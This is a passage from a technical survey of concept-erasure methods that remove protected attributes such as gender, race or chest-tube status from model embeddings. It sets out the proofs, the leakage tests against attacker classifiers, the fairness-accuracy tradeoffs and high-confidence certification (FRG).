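The result applies to protected attributes if the two distributions are the representations of two groups. Suppose group 0's vectors follow a 300-dimensional Gaussian distribution, while group 1's vectors come from a fixed list of $m$ points drawn from the same Gaussian. A single-layer discriminator on these vectors has 301 parameters. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a list of about 120,000 vectors would be enough to limit the discriminator's inference advantage to at most $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

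But a vector on the list certainly belongs to group 1, and any other vector belongs to group 0. Arora and colleagues calculate that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a Gaussian and its finite copy is $\log 2$. For two groups of equal size, this divergence equals $I(U;Z)$, so the leakage is the full 0.693 nats.

When the encoder has no task objective, this is also nearly an equilibrium. If the discriminator always outputs 50/50, it can gain very little by changing its weights, and the encoder gains nothing by changing $U$, because the discriminator's output doesn't depend on it. Arora and colleagues prove a similar result in their setting, where a discriminator that always outputs one half and a mixture of a limited number of generators form an approximate equilibrium.

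This result doesn't show that gradient descent would lead an encoder to such a list, and an attacker would have to learn the list to exploit it. But it does show that when a discriminator of fixed size fails, even at its best response, that failure doesn't prove independence.

The same paper also shows that with roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ examples, the separation that $p$-parameter discriminators achieve on a sample is within $\varepsilon$ of what they achieve in the population. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has no such guarantee for any realistic sample size. So it's feasible to check the weaker property, that $U$ is guarded against a class of limited size, but much harder to check independence.

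### Erasing features is not enough

A natural way to extend linear erasure is to add non-linear features first, but this can still leave the protected attribute recoverable. In the $\pm1/0$ example, replace $U$ with the pair $(U, U^2)$ and apply LEACE. The second coordinate has different means in the two groups, so LEACE replaces it with its overall mean and outputs $(U, 0.5)$. The new pair is linearly guarded, but its first coordinate is unchanged, so an attacker can square it to recover the group.

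Kernel methods do this with a very large set of features, which they handle through a *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies the R-LACE game in such a feature space, and kSAL does the same with a different linear eraser. Akbari and colleagues object that each method protects only against linear classifiers in the feature space it uses. An attacker who applies another non-linear function to the erased features may still succeed, as in the example.

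The goal is instead a representation $U$ that stays uninformative about the attribute $Z$ after *any* later feature map. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) measures how far $U$ is from this goal. If $U$ and $Z$ are independent, the covariance of $f(U)$ and $g(Z)$ is zero for every pair of functions $f$ and $g$. HSIC sums the squared covariances over a complete set of such pairs, and the kernels determine which functions are included. If the kernels are *characteristic*, their functions are rich enough that HSIC is zero only when $U$ and $Z$ are independent. Gaussian kernels are characteristic.

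For two groups, HSIC is proportional to a simple quantity $D$: the average similarity within group 0, plus the average similarity within group 1, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. In the $\pm1/0$ example:

| Similarity of $u$ and $u'$ | Within group 0 | Within group 1 | Between groups | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u u'$ (linear) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $e^{-(u-u')^2/2}$ (Gaussian) | 0.57 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

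The linear kernel gives zero because it only compares means. The Gaussian kernel detects the difference at once, with no discriminator to train.

A small HSIC doesn't imply little leakage, though. If we multiply $U$ by 0.1, $D$ falls from 0.35 to 0.00007, yet $U$ still reveals $Z$ completely. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses the same kind of rescaling to prove that HSIC doesn't determine mutual information. An encoder could therefore lower HSIC just by shrinking its output. To prevent this, that paper and Akbari et al. both normalise the vectors and set the kernel width from the typical distance between them.

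### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues built their eraser, Obliviator, around HSIC. Each round has two steps:

1. A small encoder learns to lower the HSIC between its output and $Z$. At the same time it tries to keep the HSIC high between its output and the original vectors, its own input and, if labels are available, the task label $Y$.
2. An eigenvalue problem picks out functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with the things worth keeping, from among those with no covariance with functions of $Z$. These become the input to the next round's encoder.

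The rounds matter, because when Akbari and colleagues trained one encoder on the same loss without the second step, the attackers' accuracy fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance. The encoder that had withstood their neural-network attackers but not the SVM was also a single-step version, with four hidden layers.

Obliviator was tested on erasing gender from the biographies and race from the two DIAL tasks, with vectors from BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and Llama. On frozen BERT, the strongest of ten attackers scored close to chance on all three datasets. With the best earlier method, attackers scored 12 points above chance on DIAL mention, 9 on DIAL sentiment and 8 on the biographies. On DIAL mention, Obliviator reduced the task classifier's parity gap from 21.9 percentage points to 0.6, as expected if the erased vectors were independent of race.

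Another test was whether a network with five hidden layers could memorise the gender labels of its own training examples. By the end of erasure, its training accuracy was also near chance. Overfitting can explain an attacker's failure on new data, but not a failure on its training data. The failure could still mean that the network was hard to train.

The last few points of leakage took the longest to remove. On the frozen biographies, without task labels, reducing gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to chance took 483 seconds, and 324 of those were spent below 60%. An eraser that stops early because progress has slowed may therefore leave detectable leakage.

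Akbari and colleagues write that theoretically guaranteeing optimal non-linear erasure is still an open problem. Zero HSIC would imply independence, but the encoder's loss isn't convex and balances HSIC with $Z$ against terms that preserve information. Training also uses a random approximation of the kernel on a finite sample.

### An autoencoder that receives the attribute separately

The conditional autoencoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* preserves information more simply. An encoder turns $X$ into a vector $U$ of 512 numbers. A decoder is trained to reconstruct $X$ from $U$ and the true $Z$, so the encoder doesn't need to store $Z$ in $U$. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a weight (usually 5) times the HSIC between $U$ and $Z$. Training needs no task labels and no discriminator, so it avoids the cycling that can occur in adversarial training.

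The previous section mentioned the paper's theorem about perfect reconstruction and independence. The proof takes two lines. Since $U$ is a function of $X$, and $U$ is independent of $Z$,

$$I(X;U) = I(U;Z) + I(X;U|Z) = 0 + H(X|Z) - H(X|U,Z)$$

If the decoder reconstructs $X$ exactly from $U$ and $Z$, the last term is zero. $U$ then retains $H(X|Z)$, which by the same equation is the most that any function of $X$ independent of $Z$ can retain. The paper calls such a representation perfectly guarded against non-linear attackers.

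This theorem assumes there is no leakage and adds only that no information has been lost unnecessarily. The paper doesn't claim that training will meet the conditions.

$U$ can also retain the most information about $X$ and still be useless for predicting $Y$. Suppose $X$ contains both $Y$ and $Z$, the labels from the earlier example that agree 80% of the time. The only $U$ that meets both conditions, apart from renaming its values, records whether $Y$ and $Z$ match. It's independent of $Z$ because the match rate is 80% in each group, and the decoder can recover $Y$ from $U$ and $Z$. The theorem's conditions all hold, and $U$ retains 0.500 nats about $X$. But the match rate is also 80% for each value of $Y$, so $U$ alone gives a classifier no information about $Y$. The earlier noisy encoder, which erased $Y$ for 60% of people, kept 0.277 nats about $Y$ with no leakage. Anyone who knows $Y$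 can also combine it with $U$ to work out $Z$, which motivates erasure within each task label.

In practice the autoencoder kept more task information than Obliviator. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, with gender accuracy near 56%, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Obliviator kept it at 56% without task labels and 61% with them. These figures come from the best of five training runs, chosen by task accuracy minus leakage.

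### What attackers recovered

The paper's main attacker is a network with five hidden layers. As a check, it trained three other kinds on the erased BERT vectors:

| | Always guess the majority | Four-layer network | SVM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| DIAL mention, race | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| DIAL sentiment, race | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

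On DIAL mention, the crudest attacker, nearest-neighbour, did best. It only looks up the most similar training examples, but it beat the network by more than 4 points. An accuracy of 57.3% on a balanced attribute implies a leakage of at least 0.011 nats. The DIAL sentiment row is harder to interpret because the groups are unequal.

An experiment on toxic text shows more clearly that attackers can miss information still in the vectors. The paper compared its autoencoder with MiMiC, which shifts and rescales vectors so that one group's mean and covariance match the other's. New attackers detected toxicity in MiMiC's output with 71.3% accuracy, down from 86.8% for the original vectors. But MiMiC's map is invertible, so it can't remove information. When the attackers first undid the map, their accuracy rose to 84.9%.

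Set beside the proofs, the attack results look like this:

| Method | What its theory establishes | What non-linear attackers can recover |
|---|---|---|
| R-LACE and LEACE | With equal means, no linear classifier gains on a convex loss | Everything, in the $\pm1/0$ example |
| Kernel versions of linear erasers | The same, within one kernel's features | At least 8 to 12 points above chance for kSAL on frozen BERT |
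| Obliviator | Zero HSIC means independence, but not that training gets there | Close to chance with the strongest of ten attackers |
| Conditional autoencoder | Independence plus reconstruction loses nothing avoidable, but not that training gets there | 1 to 7 points above the majority guess |

The two methods that did best against attacks have no proof that their training removes the attribute. The linear methods' proof covers only linear attackers, so a nonlinear attacker can still recover the attribute completely.

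For the autoencoder, the paper also tested independence directly, without training an attacker. It computed HSIC on held-out data, then shuffled the $Z$ labels 500 times to see how large HSIC would be by chance. It repeated this on 20 separate subsamples and counted how often the test rejected independence at the 5% level:

| People per subsample | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL mention, after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
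| DIAL sentiment, after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Either dataset, before erasure | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

If $U$ and $Z$ were independent, about one test in 20 would reject by chance, whatever the sample size, and the probability of ten or more rejections would be roughly one in 90 million. So both representations still leak, although HSIC was at least 67 times smaller than before erasure. A developer who had tested only 1,000 people at a time would have found no sign of the leakage.

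## Chest X-ray embeddings: attributes that are correlated with the task

The erasers in the previous section are designed to hide $Z$ across the whole population. If $Z$ is correlated with the task, hiding it this way conflicts with keeping the task information and can leave $Z$ visible among people who share a task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, by Haijun He and colleagues, works through a medical example.

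Hospitals increasingly share embeddings, the vectors that a pretrained model computes from their X-rays, instead of the images. Suppose the recipient is allowed to use the embeddings to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Doctors often treat one by inserting a chest tube, so an embedding that reveals a tube also reveals part of the patient's treatment history. Here $Y$ indicates whether there is a pneumothorax and $Z$ indicates whether there is a tube. The data are 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, of which 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a tube and 1,253 show both.

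### Two ways to guess who has a tube

Even without the embedding, an attacker who knows the diagnosis can make a good guess about whether an image shows a tube. About 39% of the images with a pneumothorax show one, compared with 1% of the others. No eraser can prevent this inference, because it uses only the label that the recipient is meant to learn. Conditional leakage is what $U$ adds to this inference, meaning any dependence between $U$ and $Z$ among images with the same diagnosis.

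He and colleagues measure both with the AUROC, the probability that a random image with a tube gets a higher score than a random image without one, counting ties as half. Let $\beta$ be the difference between the two groups in how often $Y=1$. An attacker who uses only the label can reach

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

For example, suppose a pneumothorax appears in 80% of the images with a tube and 30% of the images without one. If the score is the diagnosis itself, an image with a tube scores higher than an image without one with probability $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, and the two tie with probability $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is $0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75$. In the Dunedin data, the rates are 88% and 11%, so $\beta = 0.77$ and the ceiling is 0.886.

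If there is no conditional leakage, the ceiling also applies to attackers who have $U$, because their scores depend on $Z$ only through $Y$. If $A$ is the probability that an image with $Y=1$ scores higher than one with $Y=0$, the AUROC for the tube is $\frac12 + \beta(A - \frac12)$, which can't exceed the ceiling because $A$ lies between 0 and 1.

An attacker who beats the ceiling has therefore found conditional leakage. But a lower score doesn't rule it out, because an attacker can be good at comparing images with the same diagnosis and bad at comparing images with different ones. The paper's *conditional AUROC* avoids this problem by comparing only images with the same diagnosis, and it is 0.5 when there is no conditional leakage.

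### Equal means overall or equal means within each label

LEACE gives images with and without a tube the same mean embedding. We could instead require equal means among images with the same diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that if $\beta \neq 0$, no representation can satisfy both conditions and keep any linear signal about the task.

The proof is short. Take any linear score, and suppose its average within each diagnosis doesn't depend on the tube. Call the two averages $s_0$ and $s_1$. If a share $\pi_z$ of group $z$ has a pneumothorax, the group's average score is $s_0 + \pi_z(s_1 - s_0)$, so the groups differ by

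$$\beta\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

For the overall means to be equal, this must be zero. Since $\beta \neq 0$, the score must have the same average for both diagnoses, which leaves no linear task signal.

The paper illustrates the conflict with a cloud of points in two dimensions. A simpler version has $X = (Y, Z)$, with the 80% and 30% rates from above. LEACE turns the first coordinate into $Y - 0.5Z$ and the second into a constant. An eraser that works within each diagnosis can keep $Y$ and replace the second coordinate with the best guess of $Z$ from $Y$. Leaving out constants, the informative coordinate is:

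| Image | Original $Y$ | After LEACE | After erasing within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax, no tube | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pneumothorax, tube | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

After LEACE, the coordinate averages 0.3 in both groups, as required. But among images with a pneumothorax, it now shows exactly which ones have a tube. The gap between a treated pneumothorax and a healthy lung without a tube has halved, from 1 to 0.5. Real embeddings are noisy, so a narrower gap means more mistakes on the task.

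A non-linear eraser can't avoid the conflict. The paper's second result assumes full independence instead of equal means. If $\beta \neq 0$ and $U$ is independent of $Z$ but still informative about $Y$, then $U$ must have conditional leakage. The noisy encoder in the 80% example, which replaced some labels with a blank, had conditional leakage.

### TC-LEACE

He and colleagues propose Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which makes the group means equal within each label. It computes the covariance between $X$ and $Z$ separately for $Y=0$ and $Y=1$, then removes both directions the same way LEACE removes one. The hospital needs $Y$ and $Z$ for its own images to fit TC-LEACE, but can then apply the same affine map to every new image without either label.

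By design, TC-LEACE keeps the association between $U$ and $Z$ that comes from the diagnosis. It therefore doesn't satisfy LEACE's condition when $\beta \neq 0$, unless the linear task signal disappears. Its guarantee also covers only linear dependence and is exact only on the data used to fit it.

They tested both erasers on embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The attackers were logistic regressions and small neural networks, and all scores are AUROCs on new patients:

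| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker still reached 0.771 within each diagnosis, but two natural checks would miss this leakage. A linear attacker scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and the best attack from the embedding alone scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. A hospital that relied on the first row would also pick the wrong eraser, since TC-LEACE appears to leak more there only because it keeps what the diagnosis already reveals.

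TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's performance loss under LEACE. Hiding the tubes with LEACE made the classifier worst at recognising the patients who had them. Its AUROC for telling treated pneumothoraces from healthy images without a tube fell from about 0.95 to 0.61, as the toy example would suggest, but for untreated ones it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81.

But TC-LEACE didn't make the tubes any harder for neural networks to detect, and it didn't fully block linear prediction on new patients either. Logistic regression scored 0.624 within each diagnosis, slightly more than the 0.606 after LEACE. One likely reason is that only 170 images in the whole dataset show a tube without a pneumothorax, which is few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When the researchers fitted TC-LEACE on the embeddings to be released, logistic regression scored 0.502 and 0.483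 in the two diagnosis groups, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 for LEACE, so the linear leakage that remains after LEACE isn't just sampling error.

A previously proposed method for medical embeddings did worse than no protection. It takes the average difference between embeddings of images with and without a tube, and subtracts it from the embedding of every image with a tube. Part of that difference exists only because pneumothorax is more common in images with a tube, so the subtraction can make the tube easier to detect among images with the same diagnosis. The method raised a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944, and from 0.803 to 0.946 on embeddings from another medical model.

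### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

The X-rays provide only one value of $\beta$, so He and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 labelled attributes, such as smiling or wearing a necktie. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other as $Z$, on four image models. The values of $|\beta|$ ranged from 0 to 0.684.

After LEACE, the average conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. LEACE left at least 91% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the AUROC's distance from 0.5. LEACE failed mostly against neural networks, since on one model, CLIP, a logistic regression that knew the task label reached only 0.579.

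TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depended on the strength of the correlation. In the third of pairs with the largest $|\beta|$, it avoided about two thirds of the task loss that LEACE caused on comparisons between the two attribute groups. In the third with the smallest, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. TC-LEACE's conditional AUROC was 0.004 to 0.009 lower than LEACE's.

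Before erasing anything, a hospital can estimate how much performance a linear classifier would lose to LEACE. If the scores are roughly normal, the separation between classes is multiplied by $1-\beta$ for pairs that follow the correlation and by $1+\beta$ for pairs that go against it. With $\beta = 0.5$, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 within each group would drop to 0.74 on the first kind of pair and rise to 0.97 on the second. Across the CelebA pairs, these predictions, made from the original embeddings, explained 92% to 96% of the variation in the loss.

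### A limit that holds for any algorithm

Neural networks lost little task accuracy after LEACE because LEACE hadn't made the embeddings independent of the tube. Full independence would have lowered their accuracy too. In their 2020 work on obfuscation, Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the task error that holds no matter how $U$ was produced.

Let $\text{Err}_0$ and $\text{Err}_1$ be the task error rates in the two groups, and let $\text{Adv}$ be the largest inference advantage that any attacker can get from $U$. Let $D$ be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits, between the distributions of $Y$ in the two groups. If $\text{Adv} \le D$, then

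$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ \ge\ \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{D} - \sqrt{\text{Adv}}\right)^2$$

The proof uses the fact that the square root of this divergence is a true distance, so a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Go from the true labels in group 0 to the true labels in group 1 by way of the classifier's predictions:

1. From the true labels in group 0 to the predictions in group 0, the distance is at most $\sqrt{\text{Err}_0}$, because a classifier that is rarely wrong must output roughly the right share of each label.
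2. From the predictions in group 0 to those in group 1, the distance is at most $\sqrt{\text{Adv}}$. The predictions are computed from $U$, and processing $U$ can't make the groups easier to tell apart.
3. From the predictions in group 1 to the true labels there, the distance is at most $\sqrt{\text{Err}_1}$.

The direct distance is $\sqrt{D}$, so $\sqrt{\text{Err}_0} + \sqrt{\text{Err}_1} \ge \sqrt{D} - \sqrt{\text{Adv}}$. Since $\sqrt{2(a+b)} \ge \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, squaring gives the result.

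*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* takes the same route with total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no label is just the difference in rates. The three legs are then at most $\text{Err}_0$, $\text{Adv}$ and $\text{Err}_1$, with no square roots:

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ \ge\ |\beta| - \text{Adv}$$

This version is much stronger. With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, $D = 0.191$ and the two bounds are:

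| Largest inference advantage | Jensen–Shannon bound | Total variation bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.096 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | none | 0.30 |

A classifier can achieve the 0.50 in the first row by accepting half of each group, wrongly rejecting 30% of one and wrongly accepting 20% of the other.

For the X-rays, full independence would raise the sum of the two error rates to at least 0.77. Overall accuracy could hide this, because only 7% of the images show a tube. A classifier could get every image without a tube right, miss about 1,100 of the 1,253 treated pneumothoraces, and still be 94% accurate.

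Partial independence can come with only a small increase in error. In an experiment on the Adult census data, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* reports that a discriminator with a weight of 5 cut the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.032, while the summed error rose only from 0.275 to 0.295. Raising the weight to 50 reduced the gap slightly further, to 0.028, but increased the summed error to 0.360.

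### When the attribute almost determines the label

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, express the limit in terms of information:

$$I(U;Y) \ \le\ I(U;Z) + H(Y|Z)$$

The bound $I(U;Y) \le I(U;Z) + H(Y|Z)$ follows from the chain rule. $U$ reveals at most as much about $Y$ as it does about $Y$ and $Z$ together, which is $I(U;Z) + I(U;Y|Z)$, and the last term can't exceed $H(Y|Z)$. With no leakage, $I(U;Z) = 0$ and the bound is $H(Y|Z)$, as in the 80% example. If $Z$ determines $Y$, then $H(Y|Z) = 0$, so $U$ must leak at least as many bits about $Z$ as it carries about $Y$.

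The bound is weaker when one group is small. For the X-rays, it would allow a representation with no leakage to keep 0.346 of the 0.450 nats of uncertainty about the diagnosis. The bounds on summed errors don't have this weakness, because they give both groups equal weight.

Li and colleagues tested the extreme case on CelebA, with blond hair as the task and sex as $Z$. They deleted every training image of a blond man or a non-blond woman, so that sex determined the label exactly. An ordinary classifier trained on the remaining images had a representation with an estimated 0.57 nats of information about sex. Six methods for removing bias left between 0.55 and 0.57 nats, and none improved accuracy on a balanced test set by more than one percentage point over the ordinary classifier.

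Li and colleagues found the same weakness on a popular benchmark where each digit has a typical colour that the network should ignore. When they made the correlation between digit and colour stronger than the moderate levels tested in earlier studies, every method eventually did no better than an ordinary classifier. A good result on moderately correlated data is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a small medical dataset in which nearly all the patients with a disease are old.

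The bound applies to one joint distribution of $Y$ and $Z$, so data from another source, where the two are less strongly correlated, could help. In a follow-up, *SABAF*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) train an adversarial filter that removes $Z$ from the images themselves and needs no task labels. On the coloured digits, it still worked at stronger correlations than the earlier methods did.

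### What the discriminator should see

Someone who trains an encoder against a discriminator has to choose between the same two goals. The discriminator receives only $U$ if the goal is to make $U$ independent of $Z$, as in the Adversarial Scrubber, but it must also receive the task label $Y$ if the goal is independence given $Y$. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) expresses the second goal as keeping $I(U;Z|Y)$ low, which is the version of equality of odds that covers every classifier on $U$.

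Whether the discriminator sees the label changes which loss indicates successful removal. Suppose the encoder outputs exactly $Y$, with equal groups and the same rates of 0.8 and 0.3. A discriminator without the label can reach a loss of 0.561, well below $H(Z) = 0.693$, so training pushes the encoder to destroy task information. A discriminator with the label also reaches 0.561, but this equals $H(Z|Y)$, the loss it would have without $U$, so training doesn't push the encoder to remove anything more.

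The repaired theorem from the section on the Scrubber's proof carries over. The lowest possible loss for a discriminator that receives $U$ and $Y$ is

$$H(Z|U,Y) = H(Z|Y) - I(U;Z|Y)$$

so if the discriminator is at its best response among all functions and its loss is $H(Z|Y)$, there is no conditional leakage. A developer who gives the discriminator the label but still waits for a loss of 0.693 is waiting for the discriminator to do worse than it could by ignoring $U$.

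In LAFTR, Madras and colleagues gave the label to a single discriminator, whereas *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) trains a separate discriminator for each label. This method narrowed the equality-of-odds gap on the Adult data more than LAFTR did, though the two methods also used different losses. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if $U$ is independent of $Z$ given $Y$, no classifier on $U$ has a parity gap larger than $|\beta|$, the gap of a perfect classifier. Under the same condition, the lower bound on the summed error disappears.

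Hiding $Z$ within each label can still reduce accuracy. On the original X-ray embeddings, the linear classifier detected treated pneumothoraces more easily than untreated ones, probably because it used the tube as a clue. An encoder that hides the tube within each diagnosis removes that clue, but a doctor would rather have a classifier that finds the untreated cases.

For the X-rays, independence given the label is the better goal, because the recipient is entitled to the diagnosis and to anything that can be inferred from it. It's a poor goal when the labels themselves are biased. For example, if past discrimination has shaped the labels for a hiring model, a representation can meet this goal perfectly and still let an employer reproduce the whole gap between the groups.

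## High-confidence certificates: testing a frozen representation with a new attacker

The proofs about adversarial training depend on where training ends up. A developer can avoid this dependence by freezing the finished representation and testing it on data from people who weren't in the training set. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FRG, a system built around such a test. The user chooses a limit $\varepsilon$ on the parity gap and an error probability $\delta$. FRG returns either a representation or the message "No Solution Found". If its assumptions hold, FRG has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a representation on which some classifier has a parity gap above $\varepsilon$.

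### Propose, attack, test

FRG splits its data in two. In the experiments, 90% went to steps 1 and 2 below, and 10% to step 3.

1. FRG proposes a representation. It trains an encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs $X$ from $U$ and $Z$, under the constraint that $U$ looks likely to pass the later test. To estimate this, it keeps a discriminator and gives it one to ten gradient steps for each new version of the encoder.
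2. It freezes the encoder and trains a separate attacker to predict $Z$ from $U$.
3. It runs the attacker on the held-out people and computes an upper confidence bound on the attacker's parity gap. If the bound is at most $\varepsilon$, FRG returns the representation. Otherwise it returns no solution.

The discriminator in step 1 can lag far behind the encoder without affecting the guarantee, because it only guides the search. A poor discriminator makes the proposal more likely to fail.

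FRG doesn't try again after a failure. Suppose it kept proposing representations that break the limit, each with a 10% chance of passing by luck. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one had passed would be 88%.

The error probability $\delta$ is calculated over all runs, including those that return nothing. If every proposal were slightly over the limit, FRG might return one in ten of them, and all of those would break the limit. Passing the test is therefore more reassuring if most runs pass.

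### The parity gap as a covariance

Luo and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no decision $\hat Y$ and a binary $Z$,

$$\text{parity gap} = \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y, Z)|}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

To see why, let $\pi$ be the share of people in group 1, and let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the two groups' acceptance rates. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y, Z) = \pi a_1 - \pi\big[\pi a_1 + (1-\pi)a_0\big] = \pi(1-\pi)(a_1 - a_0)$$

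and $\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \pi(1-\pi)$. The variance doesn't depend on the attacker, so the attacker with the largest covariance also has the largest gap. By the bound that Madras and colleagues proved, no classifier on $U$ can then have a larger one.

In practice, Luo and colleagues train the attacker to predict $Z$ with ordinary gradient methods, but the most accurate attacker may not have the largest gap. About 66.8% of the people in their Adult data are men. Suppose $U$ is 1 for half of the men and 0 for everyone else. Men still make up slightly more than half of the people with $U=0$, so the most accurate attacker guesses "man" for everyone. That attacker has a gap of zero, yet a classifier that accepts people with $U=1$ has a gap of 0.5. To find the largest gap, an attacker should guess group 1 whenever its probability is above $\pi$, rather than above one half.

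### An upper bound from 5,000 pairs

The test pairs each held-out person from one group with a person from the other and records the difference between the attacker's two outputs, which is $-1$, 0 or 1. The average difference estimates the gap between the two groups' mean outputs.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this estimate can be from the truth. For $m$ independent values between $-1$ and 1, the probability that the true mean exceeds the sample mean by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-mt^2/2}$. Suppose the measured gap is 0.03, there are 5,000 pairs, and we want 95% confidence. FRG divides the 5% error equally between the two directions, so we set the probability to 0.025:

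$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 40}{5000}} \approx 0.038$$

The upper bound is $0.03 + 0.038 = 0.068$. The representation would pass with a limit of 0.07 and fail with a limit of 0.05.

Luo and colleagues found Hoeffding's inequality too conservative for their data. The held-out tenth of Adult has only about 800 women, which gives about 800 separate pairs. With $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is nearly 0.09, so even a measured gap of zero would fail two of the four limits they tested, 0.04 and 0.08.

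They used Student's t-test instead, which sets the margin from the observed spread of the differences. In the 5,000-pair example, the upper bound would be about 0.050 for an attacker that chooses each group half the time. But the t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, and it can fail badly if the attacker gives everyone the same answer, because all the differences are zero and so the margin is zero too. With the attacker that always guesses "man", the test would give an upper bound of 0 for a representation that allows a gap of 0.5.

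### Results on three datasets

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods, including LAFTR and the method of Gupta and colleagues. They used Adult and a set of health records, both with sex as $Z$, and Californian census data with five categories of marital status. They trained each method on 20 random training sets, with $\delta = 0.1$ and limits between 0.04 and 0.48.

FRG exceeded the limit in at most 10% of trials and returned a solution in at least 90%. FARE was the only other method that reliably stayed within the limit on all three datasets, but its representations tended to be less useful for prediction. Four of the others, including LAFTR, could meet the limits on validation data but often exceeded them on test data for the same task. All five uncertified methods exceeded the limits more often when the later classifier was trained to predict $Z$ itself.

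Twenty trials are too few to confirm a 10% violation rate very precisely. Even if none of them showed a violation, a true rate of almost 14% would be consistent with the data at 95% confidence. The trials also count only violations that trained classifiers found, so the real rates may be higher.

Strict limits can make the representation useless. On Adult, with a limit of 0.035 and $\delta = 0.01$, FRG never found a solution unless it multiplied the estimated bound in step 1 by a safety factor. It always found one with a factor of 2 or 2.25, but the later classifier's AUROC was 0.59 with a factor of 2 and 0.50, no better than guessing, with a factor of 2.25.

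### The bound covers only the attacker in the test

The upper bound applies to every later classifier only if the attacker is optimal. Luo and colleagues state this assumption and approximate the optimal attacker with a neural network trained by gradient descent.

The discriminator had the same difficulty. The earlier two-coin representation could pass the test with a linear attacker, even though it reveals $Z$ completely. The encoder on which Akbari and colleagues' neural networks failed but their SVM succeeded could also pass if the test used only a neural network. Testing more people doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong attacker's gap.

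A better statistical test can't avoid the assumption if $U$ is continuous, as Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*. The largest gap that any classifier can achieve equals the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. They show that any upper confidence bound on this distance that is valid for all distributions must equal 1, the largest possible value, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds for any sample size, even when the two distributions are identical and one-dimensional.

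This is because a continuous $U$ almost never takes the same value twice. A finite sample therefore can't rule out that the two groups have separate sets of values, like the Gaussian and its finite copy in the example based on Arora and colleagues' theorem. Lower bounds on leakage are much easier to get, since any attacker that succeeds on held-out data provides one. To show that $U$ doesn't leak, we have to assume something about the attacker or the data, or restrict $U$.

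### From an attacker's loss to a guaranteed error

Zhao and colleagues' bound on the attacker's error guarantees only 19% instead of 50% when one full bit of uncertainty remains, and it also has the same limitation.

The proof uses Fano's inequality. Anyone who knows the attacker's guess and whether it was wrong also knows $Z$, so the remaining uncertainty about $Z$ can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the guess was wrong. This gives the correct 50%. The last step then replaces the inverse of the entropy function with a simpler formula, which reduces the result to 19%. A developer can skip that step and solve for the error rate numerically.

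The harder problem is finding $H$, the conditional entropy $H(Z|U)$ in bits. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss of their best trained attacker. A valid guarantee needs a lower bound on $H$, but an attacker's loss is an upper bound, and a weak attacker's loss can be much higher than $H$. In the two-coin example, a linear attacker's loss is one bit, so the formula would give a minimum error of 19%, even though a better attacker makes no errors.

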